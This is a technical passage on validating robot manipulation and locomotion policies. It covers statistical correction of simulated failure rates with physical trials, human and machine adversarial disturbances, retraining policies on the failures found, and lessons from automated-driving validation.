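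The tester should fix the number of runs in advance and apply the same definition of failure in simulation and on the physical robot, which *MANIGUARD* could not fully do. Recording what went wrong also helps. If the simulated robot dropped the cup and the physical one never reached it, the physical trial showed a different failure and did not confirm the simulated one.

A search may return more failures than a tester can rebuild physically. Testing a random sample is better than choosing the most dramatic failures, which would favour simulator errors. If a search returns 200 failures and 12 of a random 20 recur on the physical robot, the best estimate is that 120 of the 200 would recur, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72 to 162. When several fail to recur for the same reason, such as a bin that is too heavy in simulation, the tester can correct the simulator and run the search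 again.

This procedure catches false alarms but not failures that the simulation missed. To find missed failures, the tester has to physically rebuild some scenes that the policy passed in simulation. In Hickok's study, 57 of the 126 simulated successes (45%) failed on the physical robot.

### Correcting many simulated rollouts with a few physical ones

To estimate an overall failure rate, a tester can combine a large simulated test with a small physical one. The tester simulates thousands of randomly drawn scenes, then rebuilds a random subset of them and runs the robot in each. Statisticians have developed this idea under the names control variates and prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

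physical rate in the rebuilt scenes + λ × (simulated rate in all scenes − simulated rate in the rebuilt scenes)

The first term comes only from physical trials, so the simulator's bias cannot distort it. The second term corrects for chance in which scenes were rebuilt. If those scenes happened to be harder than average in simulation, they were probably harder than average for the physical robot too, so the estimate should come down a little. The weight λ sets how much of this correction to apply.

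In Hickok's study, π0.5 failed in 37 of 45 layouts on the physical robot (82%) and 23 of 45 in simulation (51%). If a further 10,000 simulated layouts, drawn in the same way, had a failure rate of 45%, a tester who relied on simulation alone would report that figure. Setting λ = 1, which treats the simulator's gap as the same everywhere, adds the 31-point difference and gives a corrected rate of 76%.

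But λ = 1 is a poor choice here, because the simulated and physical outcomes often disagree on individual layouts. It makes the variance of the estimate about 1.8 times what it would be from the 45 physical trials alone. The best value of λ is the covariance of the paired outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones, or about 0.27 for π0.5, which gives 81%. With plenty of simulated rollouts, the variance is then

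(1 − ρ²) × the variance from physical trials alone

where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. For π0.5, ρ² is 0.13, so the 45 physical trials are worth about 52. For MolmoAct2, whose outcomes agreed in 41 of 45 layouts, ρ² is 0.57 and the trials are worth about 104. For GR00T N1.7 they are worth only 47. These values are rough, since they come from 45 pairs each, and a tester would do better to set λ from earlier data than from the pairs being analysed.

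The correction therefore removes the simulator's bias at any level of agreement, but it saves many physical trials only when the simulator correctly predicts what happens in individual scenes. Simulating each rebuilt scene 50 times and using its average failure rate can increase ρ without more hardware time, because averaging reduces the effect of random variation between runs. A more accurate simulator can also increase ρ. If the simulated outcome never varies, as with the Clutter violations in *MANIGUARD*, the second term is zero and the simulation adds nothing to the estimate.

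The number of physical trials limits how rare a failure a tester can rule out. If a tester rebuilds 45 randomly chosen scenes and the robot succeeds in all of them, both in simulation and physically, it could still fail physically in up to about 6% of scenes where it succeeds in simulation. Ruling out a rate of such failures above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 physical trials without a failure, as many as random testing needs. Claiming a lower rate from fewer trials requires assuming that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter, but in the Clutter task it reproduced none of them.

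## People as adversarial testers of physical robots

A person next to a physical robot can cause failures that a simulator gets wrong or leaves out. The person can slide a cup away just as the gripper closes, tug at a towel while the robot folds it, or ask for a different plate after the robot picks up the food. The friction, cloth and sensor delays are real, so nobody has to check later whether the failure also occurs on hardware. The person can also watch the robot to time a disturbance, and knows, without needing a probability model, that people often nudge cups but rarely throw them.

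### Pulling objects out of the gripper

Pinto and colleagues had already used one robot arm to shake or snatch objects held by another. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the arm that disturbed the grasp with a person, although the robot was simulated. Each of 25 participants watched a Baxter robot try to grasp one of five objects. When it succeeded, they pressed a key to pull the object in one of six directions. The force was fixed for each object, set so that a pull would dislodge an unstable grasp but not a stable one. The experimenter told participants to make the robot fail but did not tell them that it was learning from them.

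The robot earned 0 for a missed grasp, 1 for a grasp that survived the pull and 1 − α for a grasp that did not, where α is the penalty for losing the object. After 45 attempts, or about ten minutes, the team tested the robot with a pull in a random direction after each grasp. They compared it with a robot trained without an opponent (self-supervised training) and one trained against a program that learned how to pull. The table shows how often each robot still held the object after the random pull.

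| Object | No opponent | Simulated opponent | Human opponent, average of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4% | 38% | 40% |
| T-shape | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Stick | 18% | 54% | 67% |

Training against people worked significantly better than training without an opponent, but not significantly better than training against the program. People helped most with the stick, which came loose only when pulled along its length. People could see this, while the program wasted attempts pulling in other directions. Almost any pull dislodged a badly held bottle, so knowing which way to pull gave people no advantage.

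One participant stopped using the pulls that were difficult for the robot, apparently to help it. In another run, with all five objects in random positions, one of the researchers acted as the opponent for 200 attempts. After this training, the robot kept hold of the object in 34% of tests, compared with 22% after training against the program. A committed expert may therefore be a better opponent than a volunteer, but this was a single run.

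### Disturbing the demonstrations

*Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) brought the human opponent to physical robots and to an earlier stage, the recording of training demonstrations. One person steers the robot remotely, as usual. A second person moves or turns the object when the gripper comes within 15 cm, which forces the first to find a new grip. The second person can also move the target plate, or change the instruction after the grasp to name a different plate. One recording therefore contains several approaches and corrections, and sometimes a failed grasp and a retry.

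The team recorded 80 disturbed demonstrations and 120 ordinary ones of a robot putting fruit on plates. The disturbed demonstrations lasted longer, so the two sets contain similar numbers of video frames (96,000 and 90,000). Recording and labelling took about 46 milliseconds per frame for both sets, excluding the time of the second person in the disturbed demonstrations. If that person is busy throughout the recording, a disturbed frame takes about 70% more working time than an ordinary one.

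They then trained one version of π0 on each set. Each figure below is the average success rate across at least two subtasks, such as picking and placing, with ten trials per subtask.

| Test on the physical robot | Ordinary demonstrations | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Objects near the middle of the table | 93% | 100% |
| Objects anywhere on the table | 0% | 100% |
| Table at an extreme height | 13% | 72% |
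| Object or plate moved during the rollout | 0% | 88% |
| One camera's image blanked out | 0% | 55% |

A version trained on about a fifth of the disturbed data averaged 65% across still and changing scenes, compared with 24% for the version trained on all the ordinary data. The policy trained on disturbed data performed worst when the instruction changed during the grasp, because it had to stop and pick a new target.

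These results do not show how much of the improvement came from the disturbances. The ordinary demonstrations kept objects near the middle of the table and used one table height, while the disturbed demonstrations covered the whole table and several heights. The policy trained on ordinary data may have scored 0% away from the middle because it had never seen an object there. A fairer comparison would use ordinary demonstrations with the same spread of positions and heights. The test with moving objects also used the same kinds of disturbance as the training, so it does not show how the policy would handle new ones.

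Some of the evidence is only qualitative. Huang, Liao and colleagues also trained ACT, a smaller conventional policy, to put a transparent cup on a plate with a different robot. They report that disturbed data made the policy more robust, but give no success rates because the hardware was unstable. The gripper wavered when the cup's height changed. For π0, they describe the robot taking fruit from a moving hand and trying again after an empty grasp, but do not count how often it succeeded.

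### When a program chooses the physical trials

People usually pick disturbances by eye, but in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, a program picks the next condition, and people only set up the scene and score the result. The study tested π0 on a physical UR5e arm with three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. The conditions combined positions on an 11 × 11 grid with three table heights and three camera positions.

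The method starts with 30 random conditions. In its best version, it trains four small neural networks to predict the robot's score, then tests the condition on which their predictions differ most. Disagreement suggests the networks have too little data there. If all four predictions are similarly uncertain, the outcome may vary from run to run, and another trial would add less information.

The 20–40% saving reported earlier comes from replaying recorded trials. The researchers first ran all 2,331 feasible combinations of task and condition, which took about a minute each, or 39 hours in total. They then replayed the scores as if choosing the trials one by one. With a budget of 100 trials, the saving is 20 to 40 minutes per task. The replay assumes the policy behaves the same way each time it faces a condition, so the savings in a live test could differ.

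The program can choose only from conditions that people have listed, and the scene stays still once the robot starts. If a policy froze whenever a hand entered the camera's view, the program would never reveal this, but a person might discover it within a minute. The tester could then add "hand in view" to the program's list and measure its effect at each position on the table.

### Differences between testers

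Testers affect the result even when they only set up the scene. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets outside teams test policies on its robots, and reports that measured success varied between 0% and 100% with the same policy, task and props.

One study compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. The policies' own developers got the best results because their placements, which looked random, drifted towards positions where the robot had just succeeded. Newcomers who had read only the task instructions got less stable results. People who had recorded the training demonstrations came closer to a fair test, but still found it hard to reproduce the same spread of positions. A tester who wants the robot to fail could similarly drift towards positions where it fails.

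Yakefu and colleagues reduced this variation much as Hickok did, by having the tester move the objects until the live camera image matched a reference photograph. This makes the starting scene repeatable but not a disturbance halfway through, because by then two policies may have put the gripper in different places.

People also tend to test what they can see and reach. Moving a cup is an obvious test, but few people would think to slowly distort a walking robot's estimate of its own tilt, which toppled the quadruped described earlier. Tired testers may also push later or more gently, so *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) splits the policies into groups, with breaks between groups.

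It is also hard to estimate a failure rate from human disturbances. Importance sampling could correct for a tester's preference for awkward moments, but only if someone knew how likely the tester was to choose each one. Drawing the disturbances at random from a written list provides these probabilities, but the correction also depends on how often each disturbance happens in real use, which remains unknown.

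### Scheduled disturbances and blind testers

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make human interference more repeatable. In each trial, a person disturbs a two-armed robot once, by moving an object, making it slip or getting in the way of the arms. A schedule written in advance sets the type of disturbance, its approximate size and the stage of the task at which it happens. Because the timing depends on the stage rather than the clock, slow and fast policies face the disturbance at the same point in the task. The tester selects each policy by number, without knowing which one it is.

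The protocol cannot compensate for small samples. Over four tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 10 of 40 undisturbed trials and 8 of 40 disturbed ones. On tidying a desk, it succeeded three times when disturbed and twice when undisturbed. π0 fell from 11 successes to 5 when disturbed, but even that difference could be due to chance.

Blinding prevents testers from going easy on a policy they favour, although they may still recognise one by how it moves. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), testers also interleave the policies, running every policy from one starting condition, in random order, before setting up the next condition. The reason is the same as for the matched controls described earlier. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) also recommends that the people who record demonstrations not run the tests, because they know how to arrange a scene for success. *RoboArena*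 (2025) lets testers choose the scene and task, and collects many blind comparisons between pairs of policies. This produces a ranking, but not a failure rate under stated conditions.

A log should record what the tester actually did, since a planned 5 cm nudge may turn out to be 8 cm. Video or motion tracking can capture the time, direction and distance of each nudge. Duan and colleagues published the logs of their participants' pulls, so other researchers can study or replay them. Replaying a logged disturbance also shows whether a failure depended on the disturbance's exact timing.

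### Strong disturbances without a person nearby

Testing by hand puts people close to a robot when it is most likely to behave unexpectedly. Yakefu and colleagues reduce the danger by choosing robots that limit their own force or are too weak to hurt someone easily. A script can sometimes replace the human tester. In simulation, Liufu and colleagues held the gripper open for about a second as it began to grasp, which cut π0.5's average success rate from 27% to 15% in standard scenes. A physical robot could receive the same command, but this would not reproduce the sideways tug of someone pulling the object away.

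Testing humanoids requires stronger disturbances, and a fall can be expensive. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) tied a rope to the humanoid Digit at a height of 122 cm and pulled the robot with a falling weight. A computer released the weight from the rope after 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. The forces ranged from 79 to 214 newtons, or up to about half the robot's weight. As with Cassie, one controller kept the robot upright through some strong sideways pulls but not through some weaker ones.

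To protect the robot, the team ran at most five trials of each pull and stopped at the first fall. Five trials without a fall are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Despite these limits, an experiment damaged the robot before the team finished its measurements.

As with the stopping rules described earlier, stopping at a fall can also invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, solve this with imaginary bets. For each possible failure rate μ, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before every trial that μ is wrong:

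new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ))

Here y is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds, and λ is the stake. If μ is the true failure rate, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, so the tester can rule out any μ whose gambler reaches it. For example, if μ is 50%, a gambler who bets nearly everything on success almost doubles their wealth each time the robot succeeds and passes 20 after five successes in a row.

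Simulators help set the bets. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid. In experiments with 30 or fewer trials, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those from existing methods. The trials must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. A schedule of shoves drawn at random in advance can satisfy that condition, but a person who adapts each shove to what the robot has just done violates it.

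Other machines strike the robot instead of pulling it. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) struck Digit with a 6.4 kg ram driven by compressed air, a device that laboratories also use on helmets and crash-test dummies. Its speed was repeatable to within 0.1 m/s. The best of three controllers withstood a blow with about the momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch. Trials still vary because the robot steps and sways in place, so each blow lands at a different point in its stride, and repeated trials are needed to average over those differences.

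### Shoving a robot on video

A video of someone kicking a robot or poking it with a hockey stick shows that the robot survived that disturbance once, but not how hard the push was, how many attempts the team left out, or whether another robot would have survived the same push.

The RoboCup robot football competition uses a stated protocol instead. According to *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024), a swinging weight hits each robot three times while it walks on the spot, once from the front, once from the back and once from either of those directions. The score depends on how far the organisers pull the weight back and how heavy it is relative to the robot. The winner withstood a 5 kg weight released from 90 cm away. No formal standard for such tests existed in 2023, when ASTM began work on one (*New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots*, 2023).

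*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a person pulled a door out of a humanoid's hand four times and then blocked the doorway. The robot still finished in 65 seconds. In a separate test without interference, the robot opened the same laboratory door in 11 of 11 attempts by pushing and 12 of 12 by pulling. These results are consistent with true failure rates of up to 24% for pushing and 22% for pulling, for that door on that night. The researchers did not repeat the walk through the doorway because they feared it would damage the robot.

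Turning the demonstration into a test would require deciding in advance when and how hard the person pulls the door, how many runs to make and what counts as success, and then reporting every run. Eight successes in ten runs would put the true success rate between about 44% and 97%, which is a wide range, but a single successful run could not narrow it even that far.

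## Retraining policies on the failures found

A recording of a failed rollout shows what went wrong but not what the robot should have done. Most VLAs learn by imitation, so training one on a recording of the gripper closing 3 cm to the left of a bowl would teach it to miss. To repair the failure, a developer needs a successful example from the same scene, or some other signal that favours better actions.

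### Sources of correct behaviour

The easiest way to get demonstrations for retraining is to use the policy's own successes. If the policy fails in a scene three times out of four, the developer can train it on the one success. *Self evolved imitation learning in simulated world* uses this approach without searching for failures. A policy trained on a few demonstrations attempts its tasks in a simulator, with the objects moved slightly, and its successes become the next round's demonstrations.

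Self-imitation cannot help in scenes where the policy never succeeds. Even at a 10% success rate, the developer needs 29 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Some successes are lucky, and copying them may not teach the policy to find the bowl.

People can demonstrate a task in scenes where the policy always fails, but someone has to set up the scene and steer the robot. The demonstrations also help most in conditions similar to those they were recorded in. In *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026), doubling the physical demonstrations per task from 50 to 100 raised π0.5's average success from 67.8% to 78.9% in familiar conditions, but only from 52.2% to 54.4% with a different tablecloth, background, lighting and object positions. The extra demonstrations did not target known failures, so demonstrations recorded in failing scenes might have helped more.

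Reinforcement learning finds better actions by trial and error. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action*, train small additional policies to correct a VLA's actions where it fails, then train the VLA on the recoveries. A two-armed robot trained this way plugged in and removed a graphics card for an hour without anyone resetting the scene. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* applies reinforcement learning to robots already at work, and trains them on failed attempts, partial progress and human interventions as well as successes.

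The remaining option is to optimise the policy through the simulator. If the simulator is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in each of the policy's weights would affect the outcome of a failed rollout, then adjust the weights to improve it. This needs no example of success, but it does need a numerical measure of how bad each rollout was.

### Fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes

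Zhao and colleagues used self-imitation to retrain three VLAs on the scenes that their quality diversity search, Q-DEG, had found. They kept only the shortest successful rollout from each scene, because different successes in the same scene can give a policy conflicting examples. They mixed in 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting, the loss of old skills when new training changes the weights those skills depend on.

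They held back a fifth of the scenes from each search, Q-DEG and two simpler ones, for testing. The table shows success rates before and after training on Q-DEG's data.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Found by random sampling | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Found by CMA-ES, rewarding only failure | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
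| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

π0.5 had the largest gain, 43.8 percentage points on Q-DEG's own scenes, but it gained only 3 points on the scenes from CMA-ES. OpenVLA-OFT improved by at least 20 points on all three sets of hard scenes, which is better evidence of general robustness. π0-FAST gained almost nothing on the scenes from CMA-ES and Q-DEG.

All three policies got worse at the standard tasks. The failure rate of π0.5 rose by only 2.8 percentage points, from 1.6% to 4.4%, but an owner who uses it only for ordinary tasks would see nearly three times as many failures. The failure rate of π0-FAST more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.4%.

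Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often hard scenes occur. If an owner's scenes are a mix of standard ones and ones like those Q-DEG found, retraining π0.5 raises its overall success rate when the hard scenes make up more than about 6% of the mix. For π0-FAST, the threshold is 85%. Nobody has measured this share in homes, so a developer cannot yet say whether an owner would be better off with the retrained policy.

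Zhao and colleagues also tested retraining on a physical Kinova arm. They trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks, searched for failures in simulated copies of those tasks, and retrained it on the successes. For a fair comparison, they gave the original policy an equal amount of extra training on its old demonstrations. Each policy had 20 trials per task, and a trial succeeded if the gripper moved around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes.

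The policy retrained with Q-DEG outperformed the original and the policies retrained with the two simpler searches. The other policies often moved the gripper to the same wrong place. For example, when the target was the bowl next to the plate, the original policy often went to an empty area beyond it. These trials show that retraining in simulation can help a physical robot locate a bowl. The trials did not include physical versions of the scenes Q-DEG had found or require the robot to lift anything.

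### Why a search's own scenes flatter the new policy

Testing a retrained policy only on scenes where the old policy failed can overstate the improvement, because it leaves out scenes where only the new policy fails. Suppose the old and new policies each fail in 10% of all scenes, and their failures are unrelated. If a search returns only scenes where the old policy fails, the old policy scores 0% on them and the new policy scores 90%. The developer would report a large improvement, although the overall failure rate has not changed. A search against the new policy would give the opposite result.

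Zhao and colleagues' results for π0.5 show signs of this effect. The team also retrained the model on successes from the other searches and from scenes sampled evenly across each parameter's full range.

| Source of the training scenes | Standard tasks | Random sampling's scenes | CMA-ES's scenes | Q-DEG's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |
| Random sampling near the standard layout | 85.6% | 78.0% | 49.4% | 61.8% |
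| Even sampling of the full range | 94.0% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 71.7% |
| CMA-ES | 93.6% | 83.3% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Q-DEG | 95.6% | 88.1% | 58.0% | 81.8% |

Training on random scenes near the standard layout hardly changed success on similar scenes, and it lowered success on the standard tasks and on CMA-ES's scenes. But it raised success on Q-DEG's scenes by 24 points, most likely because Q-DEG had selected scenes that were unusually hard for the original π0.5, so almost any change to the policy made them easier. Training on Q-DEG's own data raised success on those scenes by 10 to 20 points more than the other training sets did, and that difference is a fairer measure of what its search contributed.

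Similarity between training and test scenes can inflate the result further. CMA-ES and Q-DEG both shift their proposals gradually, so a held-out test scene may have near-copies in the training set, and a policy can do well on it by learning that one arrangement.

### RADIUM: sampling failures and repairs together

The old policy's failures also lose their value as training data once the policy changes. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, call such failures stale and warn that a developer who has repaired all of them may become overconfident. Their method alternates between searching for failures and repairing the policy, so each repair addresses new failures.

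RADIUM keeps a population of scenarios and a population of candidate policies. Let J be the cost of a rollout, J* the cost at which it counts as a failure, and p(x) the nominal probability of scenario x. In each round, RADIUM samples scenarios with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(−τ[J* − J]₊)

Here [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and levels off when z is negative. With τ = 1, a scenario whose cost is 2 below the threshold is about one-seventh as likely to be sampled as an equally common one at the threshold. RADIUM therefore tends to sample scenarios that are both common and harmful, while a worst-case search may return a single extreme scenario.

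It samples policies in a similar way, with a probability proportional to

p₀(θ) × exp(−τ × the average of [J − J*]₊ over the current failures)

where θ stands for the policy's weights and p₀ favours policies close to the original. The value of τ starts near zero and rises over the rounds. Early rounds cover ordinary scenarios, and later ones concentrate on failures, which makes the search less likely to settle on one kind.

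RADIUM uses the gradient of the cost to propose better samples when the simulator and renderer are differentiable. Otherwise, it makes random changes and uses the resulting costs to decide which to keep. Dawson and colleagues generally got lower failure rates with gradients in tasks without cameras, but the advantage was less consistent in tasks with cameras. Gradients can be unreliable there because the image changes abruptly when one object hides another. Manipulation poses a further problem because contact between rigid objects breaks the smoothness assumption behind their proof of fast convergence.

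The experiments covered drones, cars, power grids and two simple grasping tasks. The grasping scenarios had only four parameters, which set the positions of the object and a distractor. Dawson and colleagues tested every repaired policy on 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from the nominal distribution, which avoids the bias of testing on failures found by the search.

One repaired policy was also tested on a one-tenth-scale physical car that used a depth camera to overtake other cars. The policy's failure rate fell from 4.4% to 0.6% in simulation, and from 25% (five of 20 trials) to 5% (one of 20) on the physical car. If the repair had no effect, a drop at least that large on the physical car would still occur about 9% of the time, so the physical result alone is weak evidence. The simulator also greatly underestimated how often the original policy would fail on the physical car.

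In the simulated version of this task, the repaired policy drove less aggressively and avoided a risky overtake. This may be the right decision, but a car can also avoid crashes by never overtaking, just as a robot arm could stop dropping glasses by never picking them up. Developers should therefore report how often the repaired policy completes its task as well as how often it causes harm.

### Fail2Progress: simulated data from one real failure

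*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failure on a physical robot. The robot uses ready-made skills, such as pushing and placing, instead of learning its movements by imitation. A learned model predicts how each skill will change the scene, and a planner uses these predictions to choose a sequence of skills.

Retraining a predictive model on failed attempts does not require examples of correct behaviour. If the robot moves a cup and the model fails to predict that the capsule inside will move with it, the failed attempt provides the correct outcome to train on. The planner can then use the improved predictions to find the right action.

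After a failure, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation from simple shapes, such as boxes with the dimensions of the real objects, and repeats the skill. If the simulated outcome matches the physical one, the method attributes the error to the model's prediction and generates training data. If the outcomes differ, it attributes the error to the simulator and leaves the failure unrepaired.

The training data are 20 simulated scenes with the same relations between objects as the failed one, such as a capsule inside a cup. For each scene, the method chooses an action whose outcome the model is uncertain about. It adjusts all 20 together, moving each towards a good match and pushing similar ones apart so that they do not all become the same example.

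Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which the robot had to organise a table with objects inside other objects. The model had already trained on 40,000 simulated skill executions.

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% |
| Added 20 ordinary examples | 13% |
| Added 2,000 ordinary examples | 16% |
| Let the robot replan after a failure | 24% |
| Randomised the failed scene but kept the action fixed | 48% |
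| Added 20 examples from Fail2Progress | 86% |

Twenty well-chosen examples helped far more than 2,000 ordinary ones. Two other prediction models improved from 10% to 80% and from 8% to 72%. On another task, which involved transport, a model retrained on scenes with three objects succeeded 87% of the time with three objects and 71% with seven.

On the physical robot, the success rate was around 80%, with ten trials for each number of objects. It fell when Huang and colleagues added noise to the robot's depth measurements. The method does not account for people disturbing the scene or robot parts wearing out, so it could misdiagnose failures with those causes.

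The 86% success rate is for the kind of task that produced the original failure. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the retrained model got worse at tasks it could already do, which is a risk after 200 passes through such a small dataset.

### Failure-boundary learning

Failure-boundary learning, a method from Chen, Cao and Shou, trains a VLA to repeat the actions that led to success and avoid those that led to failure. It first trains the policy on 50 physical demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The policy then practises in 128 simulated copies of the physical setup at once, and a program records how far each rollout gets.

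The program divides a task into stages and gives each a weight. For picking up a block and placing it on a coaster, the weights are 0.10 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping, 0.20 for carrying and 0.45 for placing. A rollout that fails 40% of the way through placing earns 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.73. The three completed stages each receive this score, and the failed stage receives zero. The method converts each score r into a training label:

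y = 2r − 1

The completed stages therefore get a label of 0.46, and placing gets −1. A positive label makes similar actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. However, a rollout that fails halfway through grasping scores only 0.225, so reaching gets a label of −0.55 even though the robot reached the block correctly.

π0 and π0.5 produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. The method applies the labels to these refinement steps, so it does not need a second network to estimate how good each action is. During this practice, it also keeps training on the physical demonstrations to limit forgetting. Without them, success in changed conditions fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

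Chen and colleagues tested the policies on a physical Franka arm with three tasks: placing a block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and inserting a plug with about 3 mm of clearance. The table shows the results for π0.5 over 90 trials in each set of conditions. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, learns here only from whether the rollout succeeded.

| Training | Successes, familiar conditions | Successes, changed conditions |
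|---|---|---|
| 50 physical demonstrations | 61 of 90 | 47 of 90 |
| 100 physical demonstrations | 71 of 90 | 49 of 90 |
| 50 physical and 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 51 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| The same, then PPO | 73 of 90 | 61 of 90 |
| The same, then failure-boundary learning | 76 of 90 | 65 of 90 |

Practice in simulation made a large difference, but the choice of method mattered much less. In changed conditions, failure-boundary learning succeeded in 72.2% of trials and PPO in 67.8%, a gap of only four successes that could easily be chance. PPO's success rate rose to 70.0% when Chen and colleagues gave it the stage-based scores.

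The simulated practice took 24 hours on four H200 GPUs and no robot time. Recording 50 more demonstrations took about two hours of an operator's time but helped little in changed conditions. For each new task, simulated practice also requires an accurate simulated copy of the objects and about two hours of work to define the task's stages.

Chen and colleagues also measured when rollouts became unrecoverable, by restarting the simulator from different moments and counting how often the policy still succeeded. After training, this happened 31 steps, or about three seconds, later. The chance of recovery rose by 21.3 percentage points near the old boundary, but by only 3.8 points deep inside the failure region. The training had therefore made small errors easier to correct but had done little for severe ones.

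### Four checks on "more robust"

A developer who calls a retrained policy "more robust" should be able to show that it still performs ordinary tasks as well as before, that it does better on failures found by a different search, that a fresh search finds fewer failures in it than the same search found in the old policy, and that the improvement carries over to hardware.

| Study | Ordinary tasks | Failures from a different search | Fresh search | Hardware |
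|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (Q-DEG) | Fails: all three policies got worse | Passes for OpenVLA-OFT, mixed for the others | Not reported | Passes on two simple tasks |
| Dawson and colleagues (RADIUM) | Passes for failure rate in random scenarios | Not reported | Passes in the examples shown | Promising, but only 20 trials per policy |
| Huang and colleagues (Fail2Progress) | Not reported | Not reported, though it copes with more objects and new camera angles | Not reported | Passes on the repaired kind of task |
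| Chen and colleagues (failure-boundary learning) | Passes on the three trained tasks | Not reported, though it copes with changes chosen by people | Not reported | Passes, with 180 trials per policy |

A retrained policy can pass tests on ordinary tasks and still have forgotten other skills. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 only on the tasks they had trained it on, but it had learned many others beforehand and may have become worse at some of them. A developer who sells a general-purpose robot would need to retest a broad sample of its skills after every retraining.

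Studies omit the fresh search more often than any other check. It matters because retraining can replace one weakness with another, as when the quadruped learned to resist pushes from one side and then fell when pushed from the other. RADIUM searches again after every repair, and in the simulated examples the repaired policies failed less often even in the newly found failure scenarios.

To check fairly whether retraining has removed failures or just replaced them with new ones, the developer should run the same search with the same number of rollouts against the old and new policies, then test each policy on the other's failures. If the search finds 200 failing scenes for the old policy and 190 for the new one, and each policy succeeds in most of the other's scenes, retraining has mostly exchanged one set of failures for another. If the search finds only 40 for the new policy, and the old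 policy fails in most of those too, retraining has removed many weaknesses and added few.

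## What carries over from the validation of automated driving

Developers of automated cars also search for failures, retrain and search again, but they share definitions and standards that household robotics mostly lacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through a physical body, finds few comprehensive safety frameworks specific to humanoids or service robots. Robot developers could save time by borrowing methods from driving, but some of those methods work only because of how roads and traffic behave.

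### How testers organise driving tests

Testing an automated driving system starts from its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) quotes the international definition, which includes limits on environment, geography and time of day. For example, a company might restrict its cars to one city, in dry weather, below 70 km/h. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a common format sorts the conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic objects (such as pedestrians). Testers then have to cover only conditions inside the domain, and the operator has to keep the car within them.

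Within the domain, testers describe scenarios at three levels. An abstract scenario states the situation in words, such as a car turning left across traffic. A logical scenario gives each variable a range, such as an oncoming speed of 10 to 20 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it. Most search methods choose values from the ranges in a logical scenario.

The same levels work for robots that navigate indoors. *RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) generated 5,480 concrete scenarios from five building maps by varying routes, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings. It simulated each scenario 20 times to separate those that reliably cause failures from those in which the robot failed by chance.

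*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studies a typical driving case in which a car turns left at a junction while others approach. Any collision involving the turning car is a failure. Each vehicle's state consists of its position, speed, lane and turn signal. With 15 values each for position and speed, a vehicle has 900 possible states, and five vehicles together have about 6 × 10¹⁴. To make this manageable, Corso and colleagues solved the problem for one other vehicle at a time and trained a network to combine the answers.

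Recorded traffic can supply the probabilities, as in the adversarial traffic tests described earlier. The later version of those tests, which used dense reinforcement learning, varied mainly moving objects and road geometry, according to the US National Science Foundation article *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*. The article adds that the approach could extend to other conditions, such as weather.

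ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, whereas much of safety engineering deals with faults such as a broken sensor. The cause may be a gap in the specification, for instance if nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded junction, or a performance limit, such as a camera that cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Most of the robot failures that searches find also occur without a fault, as when π0.5 misses a bowl because someone has moved the camera.

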